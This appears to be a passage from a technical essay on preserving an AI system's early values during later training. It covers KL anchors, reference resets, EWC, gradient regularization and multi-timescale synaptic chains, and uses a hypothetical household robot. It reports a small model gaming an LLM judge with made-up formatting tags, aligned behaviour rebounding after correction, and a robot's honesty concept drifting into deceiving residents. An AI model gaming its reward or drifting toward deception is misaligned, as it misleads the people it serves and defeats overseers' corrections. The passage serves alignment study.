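Another option is to keep β constant and let the reference drift toward the current policy. Suppose that β is 0.5 and training reaches the optimum in every round. After each round, the reference's log-odds move a hundredth of the way toward the policy's. A steady gap of 1 in favour of declining raises the robot's probability of declining to 6.9 per cent in the first round and to 50 per cent after about 130 rounds. If the gap disappears after ten rounds, the policy returns to the reference, which has risen only from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

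A slow reference therefore filters feedback by how long it lasts. Brief errors have almost no lasting effect, while there is no limit to how far sustained pressure can eventually move the robot. This is useful if the makers repeat their corrections patiently and the errors in the reward come and go, but dangerous if the reward has a permanent flaw, because the procedure keeps no record of the first-stage policy.

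The double penalty of He and colleagues keeps that memory because it amounts to a single penalty toward a blend of the starting model and the current policy, with the starting model's share fixed at α. With α = 0.1 and β = 5, a steady gap of 1 never takes the robot past 6.9 per cent, and the policy gradually returns to its starting point if the gap disappears. On the helpfulness test, the two versions of the method beat standard PPO in 58.5 and 60.4 per cent of direct comparisons judged by another language model.

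He and colleagues explain the advantage this way: the current policy becomes better aligned with people's preferences as training goes on, so a blend that includes it lies closer to the best policy. This is true as long as the reward is right. If the reward is faulty, the current policy moves toward the fault, and so does the blend. In choosing the share α, the designer therefore decides how much to trust later training relative to the first stage, and has to do so before seeing any of the later training.

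### What a reference reset does to the limit on drift

A reference reset replaces the reference with the current policy all at once, after which the penalty measures distance from the new starting point. Take β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 in favour of declining and a robot that initially declines 1 per cent of the time. Each stage of training multiplies the odds of declining by exp(1/0.5), which is 7.4. If every stage reaches its optimum and a reset follows it, the results are:

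| Stage | Robot declines | KL from the current reference | KL from the first-stage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 nats | 3.20 nats |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 nats | 4.32 nats |

The correction that stalled at 6.9 per cent under a fixed reference now almost eliminates the gossiping. A trainer who monitors only the distance from the current reference could miss how much has changed. That distance, shown in the third column, never exceeds 0.42 nats, although the robot's behaviour has almost completely reversed.

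The general formula follows from the closed-form optimum. With ρ for the first reference, the first stage ends at a policy proportional to ρ × exp(r/β). The second stage uses that policy as its reference and multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, giving ρ × exp(2r/β). After n stages the policy is proportional to

ρ × exp(n × r/β) = ρ × exp(r/(β/n))

Training for n stages at anchor strength β, with the reference reset to the current policy between stages, reaches the same optimum as a single stage with the original reference and an anchor strength of β/n. For example, four stages at β = 0.5 end where one stage at β = 0.125 would. Ackermann and colleagues derive the same result.

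The formula applies equally to correct and faulty values of r, so resets also amplify the effect of a corrupting reward. Suppose the reference policy locks a resident out of the house once in a million opportunities, and a mistake in the reward favours doing so by 1. With a fixed reference and β = 0.5, the rate never exceeds about 7 in a million, however long training continues. With resets, it passes 50 per cent in the seventh stage. A fixed anchor limits how far a reward of a given size can move the policy over all of training, but with resets that limit applies only within each stage.

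### When to reset

Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early reset method for language models, but it resets the policy instead of the reference. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the trainer keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At fixed intervals, it replaces the current weights with the average and restarts the average from the original model. Suppose a weight starts at 0, each interval moves it by 1, and the average ends up halfway between the original value and the latest one. The weight reaches 1 and drops back to 0.5, then reaches 1.5 and drops to 0.75. However long this continues, the weight never passes 2. In this simplified case, Elastic Reset limits how far the weight can ever move from its original value, so it favours retention more than a reference reset, which favours further change.

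In 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced ProRL, a method for long reinforcement-learning runs on reasoning tasks. ProRL resets the reference to keep the KL penalty from growing until it outweighs the reward. Ackermann and colleagues report that it does this when the reward has stopped improving.

That trigger makes sense for mathematics but is a poor one for preserving values. The reward often stops improving because the policy has reached the point where the penalty balances the reward, which is when the anchor restrains it most. A rule that resets the anchor at this point removes the restraint whenever it takes effect, whether the reward was encouraging the robot to stop gossiping or to start locking people out. Ackermann and colleagues instead reset every 200 training steps, a schedule that doesn't depend on what the policy has learned either.

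A person could test the policy before each reset and approve the reset only if the changes were improvements. The tests should compare the policy with the first-stage policy, because the change in any single stage may be too small to cause concern. They also have to cover situations outside the training data. A robot that has learned to decline gossip but has become less honest would pass a test about gossip alone.

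### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If n stages with resets have the same optimum as one stage at β/n, a trainer might as well use the smaller β from the start. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller models against an imperfect copy of it. The figures show how often the true reward preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary:

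| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped considerably in three of the four cases and made no real difference in the fourth. The comparison was reasonably fair because the researchers tuned β separately for each method. On the smallest Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. None of the values tried with a fixed reference matched the results with resets.

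They also compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a run without resets at β = 0.06, which should have the same optimum after five stages. After about 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. In a further experiment, they kept the original reference and divided β by the stage number, so that each stage had the same optimum as the corresponding stage with resets. This schedule clearly improved on a constant β but still did worse than resets.

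The formula therefore correctly describes where training is heading, but not which of the many policies with a similar proxy reward training finds. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the later part of each stage. The reward rises quickly and levels off before training settles into a region where small changes to the weights barely affect it. In this region, the proxy agrees better with the true reward. The next stage starts there, and the new reference keeps the policy nearby, which a weaker penalty toward the original model does not do. Resetting as soon as the reward levels off may therefore be too early. Longer stages gave a better balance of true reward and divergence, but 400 steps per stage took too much compute.

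Resets did less well in a second set of experiments on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers. Compared with an ordinary KL penalty, resets scored slightly higher on a model with 0.5 billion parameters (17.4 against 16.9 per cent), slightly lower on one with 1.5 billion (27.1 against 27.6) and clearly lower on one with 3 billion (49.2 against 52.8). Adding resets to Direct Preference Optimization lowered its scores on both Pythia models by up to 1.4 points and raised them on both Qwen models by up to 1.8. These experiments support resets as a way to learn more from an imperfect reward, but none of them measured whether any earlier disposition survived.

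### Replacing the anchor with gradient regularization

If resets work because they lead training to flat regions of the reward, a trainer could look for such regions directly and drop the reference. Gradient regularization does this by penalising the squared size of the gradient, the list of slopes that training uses to adjust each weight. Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp peaks in a proxy reward are usually errors, because true quality should not differ much between two nearly identical answers. Their method computes the gradient, shifts the weights a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same answers and uses the difference to steer away from sharp peaks. In one of their mathematics experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

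The first three rows below show win rates from the instruction experiments. The others show accuracy on GSM8K, where the reward came from either a fixed rule or a small language model used as a judge.

| Test and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
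| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Maths, judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger model's score fell from 37.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent when it was trained with a judge and no penalty. Without regularization, the smaller model added brackets and made-up formatting tags that misled the judge. Gradient regularization did best in every row, but its lead over the KL penalty on mathematics may be overstated, because the researchers did not tune β for those tasks. When they repeated the whole instruction experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with new reward models, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets came out ahead when the reward model was most accurate.

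Gradient regularization makes the robot easier to correct, because a correction that takes it far from its first-stage policy meets no extra resistance if the reward for it is smooth. Flatness is also a better guide than distance to whether a change is good, since it provides some evidence about whether the reward is accurate. However, Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can be flat and wrong, in which case their method could make matters worse. A reward that smoothly and consistently favours flattery is a likely example. The method also does not refer to the first-stage policy, so it would do nothing to preserve honesty if the reward ignored honesty.

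### Correcting first and anchoring again

The makers could instead treat a correction as a separate operation. They would loosen or remove the anchor, train the robot to decline, test the result and then make the corrected policy the new reference. Mathematically, changing the reference is a reset, but it happens once, for a stated reason and after a test.

The last step is essential because an anchor to the old policy would undo the correction. When declining and gossiping earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference itself. If the makers end the corrective training but keep the old reference, later training on other tasks pulls the robot back toward gossiping 99 per cent of the time wherever the penalty covers such questions. EWC has the same effect if its penalty still centres on the old weights. If the corrected policy is the reference instead and β = 0.5,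 the robot still declines 97 per cent of the time even when the reward mistakenly favours gossiping by 1.

For EWC, the makers also have to recompute the Fisher information, because the old estimates reflect which weights mattered for first-stage behaviour, including the gossip. The new estimates are again subject to the saturation problem, so a correction that the robot has learned firmly may get very little protection.

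After loosening the old anchor and before setting the new one, the makers risk leaving the robot's other dispositions unprotected. They should therefore keep an anchor on those dispositions, for example with stored examples that exclude the gossip. They should also keep the old reference policy so they can restore it if the correction turns out to be a mistake, though the robot would then lose whatever it has learned since.

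### Corrections that wear off without any anchor

Removing the anchor may not be enough, because a language model can revert toward earlier behaviour even when its training contains no penalty. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that a model keeps returning to the patterns of its pre-training, the long first phase of training on vast amounts of text, because the later dataset that shapes its values is so much smaller.

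Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its performance on each older dataset deteriorates at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pre-training used 100,000 times as much data as alignment training, the aligned behaviour would deteriorate about 100,000 times as fast as the pre-trained behaviour. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs whose stiffness depends on their size. In the Bayesian derivation of EWC, stiffness also grows with the number of old examples, but EWC adds an explicit term to represent the old data, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. The theorem assumes that one model compresses all the datasets together, so it doesn't explain how data no longer in use would keep pulling on the weights.

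Ji and colleagues first tested whether moving a model forward is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety, and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forward) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backward). The loss was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons. The gap varied widely, from 0.2268 backward against 0.3229 forward in one comparison on general instructions to 0.1719 against 0.1721 in one on truthfulness. On the safety data, it was under 3 per cent in six of the nine comparisons.

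The results are impressively consistent, but a lower loss does not necessarily mean that returning is easier, because the two directions use different target answers. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable text, training on it would give a lower loss even if the model had no tendency to revert. Subtracting the unpredictability of each set of answers from its loss would make the comparison fairer.

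In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested for a rebound by training Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers started with better scores, but their scores fell faster after a few opposite examples, and the decline then slowed. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was faster in the larger models. It was also faster in models with more pre-training.

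This suggests that a correction can look complete and still be shallow. It is weaker evidence that the models were returning to their pre-training, because the second round of data trained them directly toward the opposite behaviour, and a model with a higher score can also drop further. Ji and colleagues found the same elasticity when they reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first. Either kind of fine-tuning was easy to undo, which fits a return to pre-training but also the simpler explanation that any recently trained behaviour is fragile.

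Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, develop an account of the second kind. They split the change in a model's rate of aligned answers into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's own current answers. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

−(share of aligned answers) × (their concentration) + (share of other answers) × (their concentration)

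The concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities within each group, so it is 1 if the group has a single answer and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ones. Suppose the corrected robot declines 90 per cent of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gossips in ten equally likely ways. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it also had ten equally likely ways of declining, the force would be only −0.08.

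On this account, the rebound isn't specific to pre-training, and a strongly misaligned model rebounds toward alignment in the same way. Huang and colleagues report experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of text that fit the theory, including some in which less varied training data led to a stronger rebound. These results don't refute Ji and colleagues, since pre-training could still influence which answers a model reverts to. They do suggest that teaching a correction with many differently worded examples is a simple precaution.

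Huang and colleagues also found that a model realigns faster the second time, even after later training has weakened the visible behaviour. Restoring a lost correction should therefore take less training than teaching it did. But the theory applies equally in both directions, so an old fault should also return faster than it first developed, and a robot that has stopped gossiping may start again after only a few bad examples.

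Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of a return to pre-training in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless instruction examples and measured the KL divergence to both the pretrained and the aligned version. They compared training on examples with the largest gradients, which conflict most with what the model would have said, to training on examples with moderate gradients. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the large-gradient examples left the model 0.14 nats from the pretrained version and 0.25 from the aligned one. With moderate-gradient examples, the distances were 0.18 and 0.17. Attacks succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 18.4 per cent after training on large-gradient examples and 5.8 per cent after training on moderate-gradient ones.

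The data here were harmless, so the models were not simply learning the opposite behaviour. Bach and colleagues checked whether the large gradients pointed back toward the pretrained weights. They found a small effect in the final layer and none in the middle layers, and they call this result preliminary.

One recommendation is to leave out large-gradient examples when training an aligned model on new tasks. This could help protect a correction once developers have made it, without a reference policy. As a permanent rule, it would again make firm habits hard to correct, because examples that contradict them also produce large gradients. If the robot gossips 99 per cent of the time, an example of declining to gossip would be among the first the filter discards.

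## Anchors with several timescales and their use in a brain-like agent

The anchors described so far pull a system toward one stored state, or toward a reference that moves at a single speed. Synapses, the connections between neurons, seem to retain changes over several timescales at once. Kirkpatrick and colleagues presented EWC as a simplified version of this process, and other researchers have since imitated the synaptic process more closely.

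### What the mouse studies show

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions on the receiving neuron. To motivate EWC, Kirkpatrick and colleagues write that learning a skill enlarges some of a mouse's spines, and that the enlarged spines persist while the animal learns other things. They cite *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories* (Yang, Pan and Gan, 2009), but that study tracked the appearance and disappearance of spines rather than their size.

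Researchers trained mice to stay on an accelerating rotating rod and photographed the same stretches of neuron before and after. Two days of training produced new spines amounting to about 5 per cent of the total, and more than three quarters of these vanished within the next two weeks. The surviving spines seem to have mattered, because the number that formed in the first two days and still existed on day 7 correlated with running performance at 0.93. The total number of new spines on day 7 did not predict performance. Mice that lost more of their older spines also ran better, so learning removed connections as well as adding them.

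From these survival curves, Yang and colleagues estimated that the new spines that form during two days of learning and last until the end of a mouse's life make up about 0.04 per cent of all its spines, or roughly two million. Between 37 and 48 per cent of spines from the first month of life should last a lifetime. Mice trained at one month still had the skill at four months, although about 30 per cent of their early spines had disappeared by then. The mice therefore kept the skill without keeping every early connection, which fits a soft anchor better than hard freezing.

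*Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* (Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues, 2015) directly tested whether the surviving spines store the skill, which correlations like these cannot show. It used a molecular probe that marks recently strengthened spines and shrinks them under blue light. Shrinking the spines that a task had strengthened disrupted that skill, but shrinking spines that a different task had strengthened in the same area of cortex did not. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) adds that the mice that had improved most in training also lost the most skill under the light, and that retraining strengthened many of the same spines again.

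The word "erasure" may be too strong. The probe marks only recent changes, so the experiment reveals little about skills learned long before. In *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory*, researchers used light to activate the same protein, Rac1, in memory-related cells of the hippocampus. The memory weakened at once, but three days later it had partly or fully returned. Hoshiba and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a drug blocked the strengthening of synapses after mice had learned to fear a place. The mice appeared to have forgotten, yet they froze in fear when light activated the cells that had been active during learning. Strengthened synapses may therefore matter partly because they let ordinary cues trigger recall.

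Cichon and Gan (2015), in *Branch-specific dendritic Ca2+ spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity*, found another way a brain might avoid overwriting old skills. Different motor tasks triggered calcium spikes on different branches of the same neuron, and these spikes strengthened the spines active on those branches. This mechanism, which EWC lacks, protects a skill by putting new learning on other branches.

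These experiments tested running on a rod, sensing with whiskers or remembering a frightening place, and none measured anything like honesty. The closest evidence on values comes from the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, where reward learning and fear learning produce opposite changes in two outgoing pathways. This suggests that changeable synapses store whether an animal has learned to seek or avoid something. The analogy with an anchored disposition depends on the brain protecting its early likes and dislikes more than its later ones, which this evidence does not show.

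### Synapses with more than one speed

*Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (Fusi, 2017) describes the stability-plasticity tradeoff in synapses with a single number q, the probability that an event changes a given synapse. The strength of a fresh memory is proportional to q and its lifetime is proportional to 1/q, so increasing one tenfold reduces the other to a tenth.

In the cascade model, which Fusi and colleagues proposed in 2005, q depends on the synapse's history. A synapse is either weak or strong, but each state has several levels. Repeated events in the same direction move the synapse to deeper levels, where it is less likely to change. If q halves at each level, a synapse ten levels down is about a thousand times less likely to change than one at the top. At any moment the brain has a mixture of synapses that change easily and synapses that rarely change, all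 following the same rules.

*Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) replaced the levels with a chain of linked variables inside each synapse. The paper compares the chain to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, and learning adds or removes liquid there. The other beakers are hidden, and each has twice the area of the one before and a tube half as wide. Liquid spreads quickly between the first few beakers and very slowly between the last ones. It also flows back, so the slow beakers pull the levels in the fast ones toward their own. Each extra beaker makes the longest memory last about four times as long.

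The table gives the rough scaling for 100 million synapses, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors. A memory's lifetime is the number of later memories the synapse population can store before the original becomes unreadable.

| Type of synapse | Initial strength | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and fast | 10,000 | about 18 |
| Simple and slow | 1 | 10,000 |
| Cascade | 10,000 | 10,000 |
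| Benna-Fusi chain | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

These figures depend on the assumption that new memories are random, so that changes strengthening a synapse balance changes weakening it. Benna and Fusi report that performance falls drastically when the two are out of balance. A second training stage with a steady error in its reward produces this kind of imbalance, so the very long lifetimes can't be used to estimate how long an early disposition would survive it.

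Critics have also called the cascade model too abstract. *Storing and retrieving long-term memories* (2018) replies that the model can explain one experiment in which a synapse released an accumulated memory when it was next used. The review also describes a more detailed alternative with 17 parameters. Whether real synapses work like a chain matters less to an engineer, since a chain can be a useful anchor even if none do.

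### A chain with three variables

In a simple example, a weight is linked to a middle variable, which is linked to a slow one. All three start at 0, the first-stage value. In the beaker picture, their areas are 1, 9 and 90, and the tubes between them have widths of 0.09 and 0.009. At each step, the weight moves 9 per cent of the way to the middle variable. The middle variable moves 1 per cent of the way to the weight and 0.1 per cent of the way to the slow variable. The slow variable moves 0.01 per cent of the way to the middle one.

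Now suppose strong second-stage training holds the weight at 1 for some time and then stops.

| Steps of pressure | Weight when pressure stops | 100 steps later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The effect of brief pressure fades almost completely, but the effect of pressure that lasts long enough to reach the slow variable persists. The chain filters by duration, as a slowly moving reference policy does, but at several speeds, so the designer doesn't have to pick one.

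The same table can be read in reverse to describe corrections. Suppose a habit of gossiping has settled through the whole chain, so that all three variables are at 1, and the makers hold the weight at 0 for 100 steps. When they stop, the robot no longer gossips at all. A hundred steps later the weight is back at 0.40, and eventually it reaches 0.93. If the habit had come from only 100 steps of training, the same correction would leave just 0.02 of it.

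Both robots would look equally well corrected on the day training ended. Benna and Fusi show a similar effect in their model. When they weakened a synapse after a run of 5 strengthening events, the change lasted. After 50 strengthening events, the change was only temporary, even though the synapse received one more weakening event and its strength before the test was about the same. In a system with hidden variables, a test of present behaviour therefore cannot show whether a correction will last. The makers would have to inspect those variables, or wait and test again.

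They could also space the corrections out. In Benna and Fusi's simulations, three strengthening events had the most lasting effect when they were about 40 seconds apart. Shorter gaps could push a variable to its upper limit, so that part of the change was lost, while longer gaps let each change mostly fade before the next arrived. The best interval in a trained agent would depend on its variables, but one intensive session may be a poor way to use a fixed number of corrections.

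How the chain ends determines whether it limits drift at all. In the table nothing holds the slow variable, so enough pressure moves everything. Benna and Fusi connect their last beaker to a reservoir whose level never changes. For a disposition, that reservoir could be the first-stage value. Suppose the links have stiffnesses of 9, 3 and 1, the last of them tied to the first-stage value, and new training pulls the weight toward 1 with a stiffness of 1. At first only the stiffest link matters and the weight moves to 0.10. As the hidden variables give way, the links act like springs joined end to end, with a combined stiffness of

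1 / (1/9 + 1/3 + 1) ≈ 0.69

and the weight settles at 0.59. It goes no further, however long the pressure lasts. But when the pressure stops, the weight returns all the way to 0, and a correction would fade in the same way. The makers would have to reset the reservoir and every hidden variable to make it permanent.

### Two versions for reinforcement learning

Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath built the Benna-Fusi chain into reinforcement-learning agents in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018). The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible action and favours the action with the highest estimate. The researchers gave every adjustable number its own chain of hidden variables, first in a simple table of estimates and then in a deep network. The agents forgot less when training switched between two simple tasks, and they needed less replay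 of stored experience to avoid forgetting within a single task.

Unlike EWC, this method does not depend on clear boundaries between tasks. But the chain resists brief changes to all weights equally, regardless of how much each weight matters.

*Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by the same researchers, moved the chain from weights to behaviour. A KL penalty links the agent's policy to a hidden copy that changes more slowly, which is linked to a slower copy, and so on. Each copy preserves how the agent behaved over a different stretch of its past. The method outperformed baselines on simulated movement tasks, whether the agent trained on one task, alternated between two or competed against itself. Self-competition is a useful test because the opponent keeps changing, so an agent can easily forget how to beat strategies it has not met for a while.

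Suppose the gossiping robot has a simplified chain of this kind, in which all the links have the same strength, β = 0.5, the last copy is frozen at the first-stage policy, and each hidden copy settles at the average of its neighbours' log-odds. That policy declines to gossip 1 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 higher for declining than for gossiping. Every link then allows the same shift in log-odds, so n links act like one anchor of strength β/n. With one link, the robot declines 6.9 per cent of the time, with two links 36 per cent, and with four links 97 per cent.

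One, two and four stages with reference resets gave the same figures, but each further reset would allow more drift, while the chain drifts no further. The chain also keeps the first-stage policy in memory, and the robot moves back toward it if the reward gap disappears. If the last copy is free to move, the chain loses both properties, and a steady error in the reward can eventually change every copy.

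Two later methods described above use parts of this idea. The double penalty of He and colleagues amounts to a chain with two speeds, and Bonnet and colleagues' MESU makes each weight's plasticity depend on how uncertain its value is. Their tests, like those of Kaplanis and colleagues, measured rewards, preferences or accuracy on tasks. They don't show whether a chain would preserve a disposition such as honesty while the reward pushed the other way.

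### What to anchor in a brain-like agent

Byrnes's brain-like agent has three relevant parts. Innate circuits, which in humans he places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, produce rewards and do not learn. A world model learns to predict what will happen. Learned value estimates, trained by the innate rewards, score the thoughts and plans that the world model makes possible. The agent acts on plans that it values highly, so its behaviour depends on both what it believes and what it wants.

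A KL penalty on behaviour would restrain both. Suppose the robot's first-stage policy offers peanuts to guests 99 per cent of the time, and it then learns that a regular guest is allergic. Its behaviour should change even though its values have not. If the reward for offering something else is higher by 1 and β = 0.5, the robot still offers the guest peanuts 93 per cent of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for gossiping, and the penalty applies equally whether new knowledge or a new desire causes the change in behaviour. A large enough reward gap would overcome the penalty, but the agent would still be slow to act on new knowledge that required unfamiliar behaviour.

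Anchoring the value estimates looks like a better fit. The world model could then learn freely while the agent's desires stayed near their early state, which is close to the separation Byrnes wants. The 2018 complex-synapse model already does something like this, because a Q-learning agent's weights encode value estimates.

A chain of timescales helps least, however, against the danger that worries Byrnes most, which is that the agent's desires come to fit the errors in the reward function. A flaw in fixed code produces the same wrong reward every time the same situation arises, and such sustained pressure gradually moves even the slower anchors. The agent's values can recover from a brief accident, such as one resident rewarding a lie. Ending the chain in a frozen copy would limit the damage from a persistent flaw, but it would also limit what the agent could learn from its innate rewards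 about things it had misjudged early on.

### When a concept changes under a fixed value

Byrnes warns that a frozen desire can become a desire for something else. This warning also applies to anchored value estimates, as the example of the robot and the broken vase illustrates.

Suppose the world model contains a detector that responds to truth-telling, and the value of an answer is 5 times the detector's activation. The odds of choosing one answer over another are exp(difference in value). At the end of the first stage, owning up activates the detector at 0.9 and denying it at 0.1, so the values are 4.5 and 0.5 and the robot owns up 98 per cent of the time. In the second stage the world model keeps learning, and what the detector responds to shifts slightly.

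| What the detector tracks | Activation for owning up | Activation for denying it | Robot owns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | 0.9 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Residents believing they heard the truth | 0.9 | 0.8 | 62% |
| Residents being content with the answer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8% |

The value weight is 5 in every row, so the usual measure of an anchored system would show no change. An EWC or L2-SP penalty on the value weights would be zero throughout, as it would be if the weights were frozen.

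A KL penalty on behaviour would detect the change if the training data included the vase. The divergence from the first-stage policy is 0.87 nats in the middle row and 3.45 nats in the last. But the penalty would also hold back useful new knowledge, as with the peanuts.

Anchoring the concept is also difficult because its detector takes its input from the rest of the world model. If only the detector's weights are frozen, its output can still change as the rest of the model learns. Freezing everything that feeds into it would stop much of the learning that makes the agent useful. Keeping a frozen copy of the whole early world model avoids both problems but requires running two models. The old copy might still give meaningless answers about things it never learned to recognise.

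Some changes in a concept are improvements, and anchoring the concept would block them. Early on, the robot might count a statement as truthful whenever the words are accurate, even if the robot chose them to mislead. As it learns more about what people infer from what they hear, its truthfulness detector may respond less to such statements. The fixed value weight then makes the robot more honest than its makers made it in the first stage.

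A compromise is to anchor the value that the agent assigns to stored situations, as dark experience replay anchors raw scores. This value is the weight multiplied by the detector's activation, so the penalty responds to a change in either. In the middle row, the value of a denial that nobody notices rises from 0.5 to 4.0, which would make a squared penalty large. The world model could still change in any way that preserved the values of the stored situations. If its detector had drifted, the value estimates could also come to depend on another concept that still separated admissions from denials.

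This proposal rests on arithmetic and has not been tested in brain-like agents. It also depends on the makers choosing the situations well. A store containing only denials that residents discovered to be lies would not separate the top two rows, because those residents don't believe they heard the truth.

### When to set the anchor

An anchor can protect only what the system has learned by the time the trainer stores the anchor. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) studied a related effect of timing in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They first trained image classifiers on impaired pictures, such as blurred ones, and then switched to normal ones. If the early blur lasted too long, the networks never fully recovered, but the same blur later in training did much less harm. Turning the pictures upside down left no lasting damage, because the networks still learned the edges and textures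 they needed later.

These networks had no anchor, and nobody lowered their plasticity on purpose, so an early mistake may already be hard to correct when the first stage ends, before any penalty applies. The contrast between blurred and inverted pictures suggests, by analogy, that a robot that learned the wrong response to a resident's distress would be easier to correct than one whose first stage contained no distressed residents. The first could probably be retrained, while the second might lack the concept that the correction depends on. This is a guess, because edges in a picture are very different from concepts about people.

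Achille and colleagues also found that the Fisher information in the weights rose quickly early in training and then fell, and they connect the fall to the network's loss of flexibility. For EWC this is the saturation problem again, because a trainer who waits until the dispositions have settled stores better values for the weights but may record low importance for them. The makers could instead record the importance scores while the robot is still learning a disposition, as the battery study did, and later centre the penalty on the final weights.

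Starting the anchor later gives the makers more time to find faults while the system is still easy to change, but it also exposes the early dispositions to the rest of the training data. A chain partly avoids having to choose when to start, because its slow variables take up a disposition gradually as it persists. However, they take up an unnoticed fault at the same rate, so each month that the robot keeps gossiping adds to the time needed to correct it.
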